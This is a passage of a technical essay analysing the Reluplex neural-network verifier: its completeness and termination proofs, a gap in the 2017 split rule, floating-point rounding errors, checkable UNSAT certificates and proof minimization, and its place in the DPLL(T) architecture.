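| Pivot₁ on a and xᵇ, then Update a | −2 | 0 | 1 | xᵇ too small |
| Pivot₁ on xᵇ and xᶠ, then Update xᵇ with δ = 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | nothing |

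Update may move a variable to any value within its bounds, and this run uses 2. A program would normally move xᵇ to the nearest bound, −1, which sets xᶠ to 0.5 and violates the ReLU constraint. A reasonable strategy can therefore fail to find a witness even though one exists.

### A derivation for every query

A completeness proof need only describe one method that always works, however slow. The 2022 version first applies ReluSplit once to every ReLU pair. With n pairs, this gives a tree with 2ⁿ leaves, one for each combination of phases.

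In each leaf, every ReLU has become a set of linear constraints, so any assignment within the bounds also satisfies all the ReLUs. The leaf is therefore an ordinary simplex problem, with ReluSuccess in place of the Success rule. Under Bland's rule, simplex reaches SAT or UNSAT in finitely many steps, so the derivation ends as a witness or a refutation.

The |x| network with 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.4 and 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1 is a query that repairs alone cannot settle. Splitting on both neurons gives four leaves:

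| First neuron | Second neuron | What the constraints imply |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | y = x, so y ≤ 0.4 |
| Active | Active | x = 0, so y = 0 |
| Inactive | Active | x = 0, so y = 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | y = 0 |

Each leaf contradicts y ≥ 0.5, so simplex returns UNSAT in all four.

On an ACAS Xu network this method would produce 2³⁰⁰ leaves, but the proof only requires the number to be finite. The proof uses no repairs or bound tightening, so completeness does not depend on how well either works.

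### Why the lazy strategy stops

Katz and colleagues argue for termination in a few sentences and omit several steps. Let n be the number of ReLU pairs and k the splitting threshold. The solver alternates between rounds of simplex, which restore the bounds, and steps that repair or split a ReLU pair.

Each round is finite. A ReLU repair may push some non-basic variables out of bounds, but one update to each brings them back. After that, Bland's rule guarantees that simplex either satisfies all the bounds or proves that they can't all be satisfied.

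The number of repairs is also finite, because the threshold allows at most k for each pair before a split. After the split, the pair's ReLU holds whenever all bounds hold. Because the solver repairs ReLUs only when all bounds hold, it never has to repair that pair or split on it again in the same branch.

A path from the root to a leaf therefore contains at most n splits and kn repairs. Simplex runs once at the start and at most once after each split or repair, so a path has at most (k + 1)n + 1 rounds of simplex. For 300 ReLUs and a threshold of 5, that is at most 1,801 rounds. Because each path has at most n splits, the tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves, and the whole search is finite. This holds whether or not the solver resets its counts when it backtracks, since keeping them only makes it split sooner.

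The solver must also stop with an answer, not because it has run out of applicable rules. Under the 2022 rules there is always a next step:

- If a basic variable is out of bounds, Pivot₁, Pivot₂ or Failure₁ applies.
- If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, Update applies, unless the variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. In that case Failure₂ applies.
- If all bounds hold but some ReLU is broken, the solver can repair the pair or split on it.
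- If everything holds, ReluSuccess applies.

Without Failure₂, the second of these cases could leave the solver stuck. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum xᵇ is the input, which lies between −1 and 0, and the query requires an output xᶠ of at least 0.25. This query is UNSAT. In the inactive case of a split, xᶠ has a lower bound of 0.25 and an upper bound of 0, so Update cannot give it a value within its bounds. Failure₁ cannot apply either, because it needs a row and no equation contains xᶠ, whereas Failure₂ needs only the two bounds.

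In the active case, Failure₁ is enough. The new row is b = xᶠ − xᵇ, with xᵇ fixed at 0, so b is at least 0.25 and cannot reach 0.

### Bound tightening needs a limit

This argument leaves out bound tightening. Bland's rule guarantees that a round of simplex ends if the bounds don't change during it, but the 2017 implementation tightens bounds after every pivot. The argument is then circular, because the number of pivots is finite if the number of bound changes is finite, and vice versa. Both versions of the paper leave the amount of tightening to a heuristic and set no limit on it.

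With real numbers, a bound can keep improving for ever. In the query with xᵇ between −1 and 3, the row after the first pivot is xᶠ = a + ½xᵇ, with a fixed at 1. Suppose the solver also has a rule that passes an upper bound from xᶠ to xᵇ, which is valid because a ReLU's output is never less than its input. The two rules then take turns:

| Source of the new bound | Result |
|---|---|
| Row, with xᵇ ≤ 3 | xᶠ ≤ 2.5 |
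| ReLU | xᵇ ≤ 2.5 |
| Row | xᶠ ≤ 2.25 |
| ReLU | xᵇ ≤ 2.25 |
| Row | xᶠ ≤ 2.125 |

The bounds approach 2 without reaching it, so a solver that tightens until nothing changes would tighten forever. The splitting threshold would not help, because no repair takes place.

The rules in the two versions of the paper are more restricted because they tighten only the basic variable of a row, using the bounds of the non-basic ones. As long as the tableau stays the same, each row can therefore yield at most one new lower bound and one new upper bound. The solver could keep tightening bounds for ever only if it pivoted between steps. In the active case of the same query, for example, it could alternate between a tableau with the row xᶠ = a + ½xᵇ and another with the row xᵇ = xᶠ − b, and produce the same sequence of bounds. The tableau that solved this case earlier avoids the problem because its row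 xᵇ = 2a − 2b sets both bounds of xᵇ to 2 in one step.

One remedy is to allow only a fixed number of bound tightenings in each round of simplex. After the last tightening, the bounds no longer change, so Bland's rule guarantees that the round terminates. Allowing one tightening per pivot does not ensure this, because the number of pivots could itself be unbounded.

Another remedy is to ignore bound improvements smaller than some fixed amount. This works if every variable has a finite lower and upper bound, because the two bounds can then move only finitely many times before they meet or cross. Both remedies are safe because soundness and completeness don't require the solver to tighten any bounds. The missing limit is a gap in the termination argument, but it doesn't imply that the 2017 program ever looped this way.

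Narrowing a range further than the rows justify can lead to a wrong UNSAT answer. In an appendix to the 2017 paper, Katz and colleagues describe such a shortcut, which they call under-approximation. If the lower bound of xᵇ is −ε for a very small ε, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the neuron as active, which saves a split. Any solution it then finds also solves the original query. If it finds none, the original query may still have a solution with xᵇ between −ε and 0, so a complete solver would have to check that range before returning UNSAT.

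Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020) use a similar margin in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, which extends Reluplex to the sign function. This function returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 for all others, so splitting on it requires a case for inputs strictly below 0. Bounds of the form x ≤ c cannot express that case, so they use x ≤ −ε instead. Neither case then covers inputs between −ε and 0, and they claim soundness and completeness only if ε is small enough. A ReLU needs no such margin because its two phases agree at 0, so both cases can include that point.

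### The 2017 split leaves the output free

So far, both proofs have used the split rule of 2022. The 2017 version has the same overall argument, but its rules and its second lemma differ:

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive case of ReluSplit | The upper bound of xᵇ becomes 0 | The upper bounds of xᵇ and xᶠ become 0 |
| Active case of ReluSplit | The lower bound of xᵇ becomes 0 | The same, plus the row b = xᶠ − xᵇ with b fixed at 0 |
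| Splits in the completeness proof | Until ReluSplit no longer applies | Once for each pair |
| Rule for a lower bound above an upper bound | None | Failure₂ |
| What Lemma 2 assumes about α* | It satisfies the equations and bounds | It also satisfies every ReLU |

The 2017 splitting rule applies only if xᵇ has a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound, so the solver can use it at most once on each pair in any branch. The rule restricts xᵇ to one side of 0 but adds no constraint on xᶠ. A neuron in the inactive branch can therefore still have a positive output, and one in the active branch can have an output that differs from its input.

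The 2017 completeness proof nevertheless includes the claim that once the solver has split on every pair, any assignment within the bounds satisfies the ReLUs. The one-neuron query with xᵇ between −1 and 1 is a counterexample. Its row is a = xᶠ − ½xᵇ with a fixed at 1, and no assignment satisfies the row, the bounds and the ReLU together. But xᵇ = 0 and xᶠ = 1 satisfy the row and all the bounds. The 2017 split limits xᵇ to the range from −1 to 0 in one case and from 0 to 1 in the other. Because 0 lies in both ranges, these values stay within the bounds in both cases, even though they violate the ReLU.

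The solver now has no way to finish. ReluSplit no longer applies because one of the bounds of xᵇ is 0. Failure cannot apply in either case because each has an assignment that satisfies all its linear constraints, and ReluSuccess cannot apply because the query has no solution. The solver can only keep repairing, pivoting and tightening, and the threshold meant to end the repairs no longer ends them.

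The 2017 version of Lemma 2 extends this to a class of queries. It guarantees that every derivation tree has a SAT leaf or a live leaf if some α* satisfies the original equations and bounds, even if α* violates a ReLU constraint. The lemma holds for the 2017 rules because a split changes only the bounds of xᵇ, and one of the two cases allows α*(xᵇ) whatever its sign.

If the linear relaxation of an UNSAT query has a solution α*, then by Lemma 2 no tree for the query can have only UNSAT leaves, so the query has no refutation. It has no witness either, by soundness. The printed rules are therefore incomplete, and the lemma that Katz and colleagues use to prove soundness contradicts the completeness claim that follows it. Under these rules, Reluplex can return UNSAT only if the linear relaxation has no solution, in which case plain simplex would return UNSAT without any splits.

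The query about the |x| network with x at most 0.4 belongs to this class, because simplex can satisfy all the query's bounds by setting x to 0 and x₁ᶠ to 0.5. Both weighted sums are then 0, so the same values satisfy the bounds in all four leaves that the 2017 rule produces.

Any SAT answer is still correct, but the solver may never reach one. In the query with xᵇ between −1 and 3, xᵇ is already positive after five repairs, so raising its lower bound to 0 in the active case changes nothing, and Update_b keeps halving the gap without terminating. The run with two pivots and two updates shows that this query has a witness.

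The 2017 paper hints at a stronger step in its discussion of bound tightening, where it says that the solver can "eliminate" a ReLU whose phase is known, but it gives no rule for doing so. The 2022 version adds that linear constraints like those of ReluSplit should replace the ReLU.

### How the 2022 rules close the gap

The 2022 split rules out xᵇ = 0 and xᶠ = 1 in both cases of the one-neuron query. In the inactive case, xᶠ can be at most 0, and in the active case, b would be 1 instead of 0. Simplex then finds a contradiction in each case, as in the run described earlier.

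Lemma 2 had to change along with the rule. Its 2017 form is false for the new split, since xᵇ = 0 and xᶠ = 1 satisfy the root's equations and bounds but not those of either child. The 2022 version requires α* to satisfy the ReLU constraints, so it guarantees only that solutions of the query are preserved, which is enough for soundness. The split can now eliminate solutions of the linear relaxation that violate a ReLU constraint, which makes a refutation possible.

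A split can achieve this without adding an equation. Marabou's current splits change only bounds, like those of 2017, but they can enforce a phase because the tableau contains the equation with x_aux from the start. The 2017 tableau has no such equation linking xᶠ to xᵇ, so no bound on xᵇ alone can make the two agree.

### What the 2017 program did

The 2017 experiments are strong evidence that the program enforced more than the printed rule. One property requires an ACAS Xu network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues report UNSAT for this property after 58,914 splits. Their strategy splits only when simplex has satisfied every bound, so the linear relaxation of at least one of the queries involved had a solution, rounding errors aside. By Lemma 2, the printed rules could not have returned UNSAT for that query.

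The paper does not explain how the program enforced the phases. The program could have added the equation xᶠ = xᵇ or merged the two variables into one, but the published descriptions do not show which it did.

Other researchers described the stronger split early on. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) state that Reluplex splits a ReLU into one case with xᶠ = 0 and xᵇ ≤ 0 and another with xᶠ = xᵇ and xᵇ ≥ 0. They don't say whether they took this from the code or assumed it. They repeat the description in their later paper, and Albarghouthi also includes the equations in his account of the split.

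The 2017 paper by Bunel and Turkaslan's group also attributes a tighter relaxation to Reluplex than the one Katz and colleagues give. For a ReLU whose phase is still open, this relaxation requires xᶠ to be at least xᵇ and at most the upper bound of xᵇ, as well as xᶠ ≥ 0. These inequalities would not close the gap by themselves. In the one-neuron query, xᵇ = 0 and xᶠ = 1 satisfy all three, and this assignment remains allowed in the active case unless the split adds the equation xᶠ = xᵇ.

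Amir and colleagues published the corrected rule in November 2020, before the journal version appeared in 2022. They state it with the operation addEq and cite an extended version of the Reluplex paper, but do not mention that the rule had changed. Earlier in 2020, Wu and colleagues had called Reluplex "sound, complete and terminating" and written only that a split adds "the appropriate constraints" for each phase. No published work appears to discuss the gap, and the 2022 version presents its new rule without calling it a correction.

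## What floating-point arithmetic does to the guarantee

The soundness proofs assume that the solver computes every coefficient and value exactly. The 2017 program uses double-precision floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to about 16 significant digits. The proofs therefore cover the rules but not the program, which can return a wrong answer.

### Why the program rounds

SMT solvers usually store numbers as exact fractions, which can grow long. The product of two fractions with ten-digit denominators may have a twenty-digit denominator, and a pivot multiplies and divides such fractions throughout the tableau. Katz and colleagues write that exact computation is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point, and a query on a large network can take millions of pivots. In the ACAS Xu query about "clear of conflict", a million pivots could change about 190 billion coefficients.

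A single rounding error is tiny, but a pivot can magnify it. The pivot divides a row by the coefficient of the entering variable, so a very small coefficient produces very large ones. Rounding can create such small coefficients in the first place. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes to about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. Suppose that this number is a coefficient in the tableau

s₁ = (0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3)p + q
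s₂ = p + q.

In exact arithmetic p drops out of the first row, so no pivot can exchange it with s₁. The computed coefficient is not 0, however. If s₁ belongs to a ReLU pair, PivotForRelu allows the exchange, because it requires only a nonzero coefficient. With K for the inverse of that coefficient, about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, the new rows should be

p = Ks₁ − Kq
s₂ = Ks₁ + (1 − K)q.

Double precision rounds 1 − K to −K, which makes the two right-hand sides identical. The tableau now implies s₂ = p, although the original equation was s₂ = p + q.

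Implementers of simplex try to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers, and Katz and colleagues did the same. When a row has several possible entering variables, the solver can choose one with a larger coefficient.

The argument that an UNSAT answer is correct relies on pivots never changing the set of assignments that satisfy the equations. Rounding errors in a tableau row can change that set, so the Failure rule may apply and return UNSAT even though the query has a solution.

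### What counts as broken

Rounding also affects the tests that decide which rule applies. Two computed values that should be equal often differ in the last digit, so a program that tested xᶠ = max(0, xᵇ) exactly would keep repairing ReLUs that are already correct. Numerical programs usually accept differences up to a small limit, called a tolerance.

In the one-neuron query with xᵇ between −1 and 3, each Update_b repair in exact arithmetic halves the gap between xᵇ and xᶠ but never closes it. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and no splitting threshold, the run stops after 20 repairs, when xᵇ is about 1.9999981 and xᶠ is about 1.9999990. The solver returns SAT, which is correct because xᵇ = xᶠ = 2 is an exact solution.

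If the upper bound of xᵇ were 1.9999999, the query would be UNSAT, but the same 20 repairs would still end in SAT. Running the network on the reported input exposes this mistake, because the output is 1.9999981 while the query requires 1.9999990.

Without a tolerance, the solver can make the opposite mistake. For example, the row x = p + q with p ≥ 0.1, q ≥ 0.2 and x ≤ 0.3 has only one solution, with all three variables at their bounds. Bound tightening adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004 in double precision, so the lower bound of x exceeds its upper bound and Failure₂ returns UNSAT. A tolerance prevents this error, but no single value suits every query. A wrong UNSAT answer is also harder to detect than a wrong SAT answer, because it supplies no input to test.

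### Measuring the error and rebuilding the tableau

Katz and colleagues added two safeguards. The first measures how far the current assignment has drifted from the starting equations. The program takes the current values of the variables that were non-basic at the start and computes from them what the other variables should be. It then adds up the differences:

error = Σ |α(xᵢ) − Σ T₀ᵢⱼ·α(xⱼ)|.

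The outer sum runs over the variables that were basic at the start, the inner sum over those that were non-basic, and T₀ᵢⱼ is a coefficient of the starting tableau. The program computes this error after every 5,000 pivots.

If the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, the second safeguard rebuilds the tableau. The program returns to the starting equations and uses a short series of pivots to reach the current set of basic variables. These pivots also introduce rounding errors, but there are far fewer of them. The "clear of conflict" tableau has 309 rows, so 309 pivots are enough to reach any set of basic variables, even if the search took a million. Most of the experiments needed two rebuilds or fewer.

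Few rebuilds are a good sign, but the test can miss damage. In the example with s₁ and s₂, suppose p is 0 and the other three variables are 1. These values satisfy both starting equations, so the measured error is 0, yet the damaged row gives s₂ = 0. The test can detect the error only after an update has used that row. A solver could also apply Failure to a damaged row between two measurements, or derive a wrong bound from it. Rebuilding the tableau restores its coefficients but does not remove a wrong bound.

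Katz and colleagues say that the safeguards increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness, a goal they left for later work. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, an attacker might also deliberately exploit a verifier's rounding errors.

### Proofs that another program can check

The later remedy leaves the fast arithmetic in the solver and has a second program check each UNSAT answer. This is the purpose of the certificates that Isac and colleagues added to Marabou, which rest on a variant of Farkas' lemma. Write the equations as A·V = 0, where V lists the variables, and let l and u be their bounds. Then exactly one of two statements is true:

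- Some V within the bounds satisfies A·V = 0.
- Some list of weights w, one for each equation, makes the weighted sum of the left-hand sides negative for every V within the bounds.

In the second case there is no solution, because a solution would make every left-hand side 0 and so the sum 0 as well. To test given weights, a checker first works out the coefficient cᵢ of each variable in the weighted sum. The largest possible value of the sum is

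Σ cᵢ·u(xᵢ) + Σ cᵢ·l(xᵢ),

where the first sum covers positive coefficients and the second covers negative ones. The weights prove UNSAT if this value is below 0.

The one-neuron query with xᵇ between −1 and 1 has a complete proof of this kind. In Marabou's encoding it has two equations,

a − xᶠ + ½xᵇ = 0
xᶠ − xᵇ − x_aux = 0,

with a fixed at 1. The proof is a tree with one split and two leaves:

| Leaf | Bounds from the split | Weights | Weighted sum | Largest value |
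|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | xᵇ ≤ 0, xᶠ ≤ 0 | −1, 0 | −a + xᶠ − ½xᵇ | −0.5 |
| Active | xᵇ ≥ 0, x_aux ≤ 0 | −1, −1 | −a + ½xᵇ + x_aux | −0.5 |

A checker first confirms that the root of the tree matches the query. It then visits every node, adds the bounds from each split, and confirms that the branches cover both phases of a ReLU in the query. At each leaf it tests the weights. None of this requires division, the step that magnified the error in the pivot above.

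Marabou finds the certificate's weights as it runs. Every row of the tableau is a weighted sum of the starting equations, and Marabou records the weights in each sum. It also stores one list of weights for each variable's current lower bound and another for its current upper bound. When it tightens a bound, it combines the lists for the bounds it used. In the earlier two-input example from Isac and colleagues, the first equation gives x₁ᵇ ≥ 1. Adding x₁ᵇ − x₁ᶠ = 0 gives x₁ᶠ ≥ 1. Multiplying both weights by −2 and adding the equation for x₂ᵇ gives x₂ᵇ ≤ −2. The weights are then −2, 1 and −2, as in the certificate shown there. Storing a separate proof for each tightening would take much more memory, since a run can contain many thousands of tightenings.

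Repairs leave no trace in such a proof, because it consists only of equations, bounds and weights. Errors that build up over millions of pivots therefore do not reach the checker unless they affect the weights, bounds or splits in the proof. Inexact weights are often good enough. If the second weight in the active leaf were −0.999 instead of −1, the weighted sum would be

−a + 0.001xᶠ + 0.499xᵇ + 0.999x_aux.

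If xᶠ is at most 1, its largest value is still −0.5. Larger errors can make the test fail, but a checker that uses exact arithmetic never accepts a false proof, no matter how the solver found the weights.

### How often the proofs pass

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 ACAS Xu queries, and Marabou found 113 of them UNSAT. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77 of those leaves. For 97 of the 113 queries, every leaf passed. Most of the others had only a few failed leaves, but one had many, possibly because of very small coefficients in its equations.

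A failed leaf means the proof is wrong, but the answer may still be right. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic, and it found each one UNSAT in under 20 seconds. Solvers like this are too slow for whole networks, but by the time Marabou reaches a leaf, the splits have made the problem much simpler.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, but Isac and colleagues had switched off the bound-tightening methods in Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. They left on the preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the proof begins, so checking a proof does not reveal preprocessing errors.

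*PICID* reports a broader test. Picid, a verifier built on Marabou, writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, so that existing checkers can read them. In this format the bounds also receive weights. For the active leaf above, the equations contribute −a + ½xᵇ + x_aux, which equals 0, and the bounds contribute three terms that are at least 0:

(a − 1) + ½(1 − xᵇ) + (0 − x_aux).

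Everything cancels except −½, so the constraints imply −½ ≥ 0. Picid and Carcara, the independent checker used in the test, both do this conversion with arbitrary-precision numbers.

Before the solver writes a proof for a leaf, it checks the weights itself. If they fail, it marks a gap in the proof for a more exact solver to fill.

| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Valid proofs | Proofs with holes | Invalid proofs |
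|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 98 | 97 | 1 | 0 |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| SAFENLP (text) | 249 | 203 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST_FC (handwritten digits) | 212 | 204 | 0 | 0 |

*PICID* reports that over 99.9% of the proofs were valid, but by these counts 510 of 514 were, or 99.2%. The table gives no result for another 54 UNSAT answers, either because preprocessing settled the query without producing a proof or because the checker ran out of time or memory.

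Picid gave one wrong answer, returning UNSAT for a CERSYVE query for which Marabou found a solution. The holes in Picid's proof marked the parts of the search where it could have lost the solution, but a user who saw only "UNSAT" would have had no warning. The 77 failed leaves in 2022 turned out to be harmless, but this error shows that such failures are not harmless for every network.

### Verified checkers

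*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a result checked by an external checker is only as reliable as that checker. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it can misjudge a leaf whose largest value is very close to 0. Carcara avoids rounding, but nobody has formally verified its code.

The Imandra checker of Desmartin and colleagues addresses both problems, because it computes exactly and Imandra can prove theorems about the same code that it runs. In 2024, they left the soundness proof for the whole algorithm to later work. The published version, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, proves that if the checker accepts a proof tree, the query at its root has no solution.

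On two benchmarks, the Imandra checker took on average 4.56 to 4.76 times as long as the original verification and checking. *PICID* reports that the checker also does not support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

Other proof tools do not yet make full use of the verified checker. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to carry results about a network into a larger proof about the system it controls. Its Imandra version treats a property established by an external verifier as an axiom, so Imandra accepts it without proof. Importing the verifier's proof and running the verified checker on it is future work.

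Proofs must also cover the shortcuts that verifiers use on larger networks, such as abstraction, which replaces the network with a simpler one whose possible behaviours include those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving separately that the simpler network has the property and that the replacement was valid. Existing tools can handle the first part, and the paper's preliminary method produces proofs for the second.

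Even an exact proof treats the network as a function on real numbers. The computer that runs the network rounds the weighted sums, so an input that only just satisfies the property in the proof may still violate it in use.

### Smaller proofs

On ACAS Xu, an average proof contains about 302,000 lists of weights. Many of them support bounds that the solver derived from ReLUs but never needed for a contradiction. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes these lists by working backward from each leaf. In the leaf's weighted sum, a variable with a positive coefficient contributes its upper bound, and one with a negative coefficient contributes its lower bound. The method keeps the derivations of those bounds and examines each derivation in the same way.

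A second step uses the margin by which a leaf passes. The active leaf above has a largest value of −0.5. Suppose a derivation had lowered the upper bound of xᵇ from 1.4 to 1. With the old bound, the largest value would be −0.3, which is still negative, so the proof does not need that derivation.

Across six benchmarks, the best of the three algorithms made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The solver can also save memory by deleting unused derivations during the search. With a 16 GB limit, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, compared with none when using the backward analysis alone. The number of queries proved UNSAT rose from 82 to 107, while 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit.

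## Reluplex as a theory solver in the DPLL(T) architecture

An UNSAT certificate separates the case splits, which form its tree, from the linear arithmetic in its leaves. SMT solvers divide the search in the same way. Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex for the DPLL(T) architecture, in which a SAT engine manages the cases and a theory solver checks the constraints within each one.

### How DPLL(T) divides the work

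The input is a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals with "or", and a literal is an atom, such as x ≤ 3, or the negation of one. The SAT engine treats every atom as a true-or-false variable and ignores its meaning, so it may make both x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 5 true. The theory solver has to find such contradictions. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, describe how the two components work together. In outline, they repeat these steps:

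1. **Unit propagation.** If all literals of a clause except one are false, the engine makes the remaining one true.
2. **Decision.** If nothing more follows, the engine picks an atom without a value and guesses one.
3. **Theory check.** The theory solver receives the chosen literals as a plain list of constraints and checks whether they can all hold at once.
4. **Conflict.** If they cannot, the theory solver returns a clause which requires at least one of the conflicting literals to be false.
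5. **Backjump.** The engine undoes one or more decisions, up to a point where the conflict forces a new value, and continues from there. If no decision is left to undo, the answer is UNSAT.

The solver returns SAT once every atom has a value, every clause is true and the theory check succeeds. Most solvers also run the check earlier, on partial lists, to avoid extending a list that already contains a contradiction.

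The clause returned in step 4 could negate the whole list, but it might then have thousands of literals and exclude only that list. A short explanation excludes far more lists. In the simplex example of Dutertre and de Moura, three bounds were enough to explain the conflict.

Three further techniques matter for the dispute about Reluplex. In clause learning, the engine keeps clauses derived from conflicts to avoid repeating those conflicts. In a restart, it drops all its decisions but keeps the learned clauses. In theory propagation, the theory solver reports literals that follow from the current ones, so the engine doesn't have to guess them.

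### One ReLU as a disjunction

A solver without a ReLU predicate needs the two phases written out with an "or". One way to turn this into clauses uses a new Boolean variable p, which is true if the neuron is active:

not p, or xᵇ ≥ 0
not p, or xᶠ = xᵇ
p, or xᵇ ≤ 0
p, or xᶠ = 0

When the engine decides p, unit propagation makes the two constraints of that phase true. The |x| network with 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.4 and y ≥ 0.5 has two such variables, p₁ and p₂. A run that begins by making both true has four conflicts:

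| p₁ | p₂ | What the theory solver finds | What the engine can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | y = x₁ᵇ + x₂ᵇ = x − x = 0 | p₁ or p₂ is false |
| true | false | y = x₁ᵇ = x ≤ 0.4 | p₁ is false |
| false | true | y = x₂ᵇ = −x ≤ 0 | p₂ is false too |
| false | false | y = 0 | UNSAT |

Clause learning does not shorten this run, because each conflict depends on the phases of both neurons. Checking earlier does not help either, because when only p₁ has a value, no constraint connects x₂ᶠ to x₂ᵇ, and simplex can satisfy all the constraints by setting x₂ᶠ to 0.5. This encoding likewise leaves the two variables of any other undecided neuron unconnected. The theory solver can therefore detect a conflict only after the engine has fixed enough phases, and in the worst case the engine goes through all 2ⁿ combinations.

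SAT answers also take a lot of computation, since the engine has to give every p a value before it can finish, which means setting 300 phases for an ACAS Xu network. General SMT solvers did poorly on these networks, which Katz and colleagues attribute partly to the solvers' lack of direct support for ReLUs.

### The ReLU as an atom

With the predicate ReLU(xᵇ, xᶠ), a query becomes a list of single-literal clauses. Unit propagation immediately makes them all true, so the engine has no decisions to make and the theory solver receives the entire network in a single call.

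The theory solver can now reason about a neuron whose phase is open. In the query above, x₁ᵇ is at most 0.4 and x₂ᵇ is at most 0. If the solver can pass upper bounds from xᵇ to xᶠ, as Marabou does, it derives that x₁ᶠ is at most 0.4 and x₂ᶠ is 0. The output is then at most 0.4, which proves the query UNSAT without any decisions.

A SAT engine is still useful when the property itself contains an "or". In DPLL(T), for example, one formula could replace the four queries about the strong right turn. It would include a clause requiring at least one other advisory to score as low as the strong right turn, and the SAT engine would choose which of the clause's inequalities to try.

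Like any theory solver whose constraint lists are NP-hard to check, Reluplex sometimes has to split into cases. Such solvers used to need their own code for trying cases and backtracking, which duplicated code already in the SAT engine. Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues removed this duplication in *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories*. When their theory solver reaches a splitting rule, it returns the split to the engine as one or more clauses and resumes once the engine has chosen a case. For example, a solver for arrays can ask the engine to decide whether two positions i and j are the same.

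These clauses may contain atoms that do not occur in the input, and a solver that kept introducing new ones might never terminate. Barrett and colleagues therefore require all the atoms for a given input to come from a finite set. ReLU splits meet this condition because the two phases of each neuron need only four atoms, for a total of 1,200 in an ACAS Xu network. Every solution must also satisfy at least one of the cases, and it does because every ReLU is in one phase or the other.

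The theory solver's own strategy must be complete and must terminate. The 2022 rules allow such a strategy if the solver also limits bound tightening. The rules printed in 2017 do not allow one because their splits do not constrain xᶠ.

Splitting on demand complicates the engine, because the set of atoms can grow during the search. Barrett and colleagues accept this because developers write the engine only once, whereas they would otherwise have to build case splitting into every theory solver that needs it.

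### One split through the interface

The one-neuron query with xᵇ between −1 and 1 and xᶠ = 1 + ½xᵇ shows how a split passes between the two components. This example assumes that the solver does not use bound tightening, which would settle the query.

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| SAT engine | Makes ReLU(xᵇ, xᶠ), the equation and the bounds true by unit propagation |
| Theory solver | Repairs the pair until it reaches the splitting threshold, then returns the split as clauses |
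| SAT engine | Decides that p is true, which makes xᵇ ≥ 0 and xᶠ = xᵇ true |
| Theory solver | Finds that the two equations require xᵇ = 2, and explains the conflict by these equations and xᵇ ≤ 1 |
| SAT engine | Concludes that xᶠ = xᵇ is false, undoes its decision and makes p false, which makes xᵇ ≤ 0 and xᶠ = 0 true |
| Theory solver | Finds that xᵇ would have to be −2, and explains the conflict by xᶠ = 0, the equation and xᵇ ≥ −1 |
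| SAT engine | Has no decision left to undo and answers UNSAT |

The split uses the four clauses from the plain encoding, each with the added literal "not ReLU(xᵇ, xᶠ)". This literal is needed because a clause from the theory solver must be valid in general, and the two phases cover every case only if the ReLU constraint holds.

Splitting on demand adds the plain encoding one neuron at a time. If a neuron never reaches the threshold, it gets no variable p, and the engine does not have to choose its phase. If every neuron reaches the threshold, the engine again has up to 2ⁿ phase combinations to search.

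### What the 2017 program kept

Besides the simplex code and the engine that repairs ReLUs, the 2017 program has what Katz and colleagues call a "simple SMT core", which provides splitting on demand. The queries they describe are lists of constraints, so the only disjunctions this core has to manage are case splits.

The program almost certainly learned no clauses. Katz and colleagues report implementing conflict analysis and backjumping, but they do not mention learned clauses and leave "advanced conflict analysis techniques" for future work. The versions of its successor, Marabou, that competed in 2021 and 2022 did not use clause learning, according to Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023).

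Nieuwenhuis and colleagues point out that an engine can discard the clause from a theory conflict after the backjump and still search every case it needs to. Its answers remain correct, but it may have to find the same conflict again.

In the earlier backjumping example, the solver finds that a neuron cannot be active, jumps back to split 5 and makes the neuron inactive. Later, it backtracks to split 3 and tries the other case, which removes everything below that split, including the finding that the neuron cannot be active. If the neuron's ReLU constraint is violated again, the solver repeats the repairs, the split and the contradiction. With four earlier splits, this can happen in up to 16 branches. A learned clause would keep the neuron inactive for the rest of the run.

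### The objection from NeuralSAT

Duong and colleagues see this as a basic weakness of the design. They write that Reluplex and Planet, another early verifier, moved the disjunctions from the SAT level into the theory solver to avoid the exponential number of cases. This had some success but did not scale to large networks, because it meant giving up clause learning, theory propagation and restarts, which make SMT solvers fast.

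The objection applies better to the 2017 program than to splitting on demand. Barrett and colleagues send every split to a full SAT engine, which can learn from it like any other clause. A small core that only tracks splits cannot learn this way. Reluplex also has a form of theory propagation, since bound tightening fixes phases without a split, but it lacks an engine that could combine these phases, and the reasons for them, with earlier conflicts.

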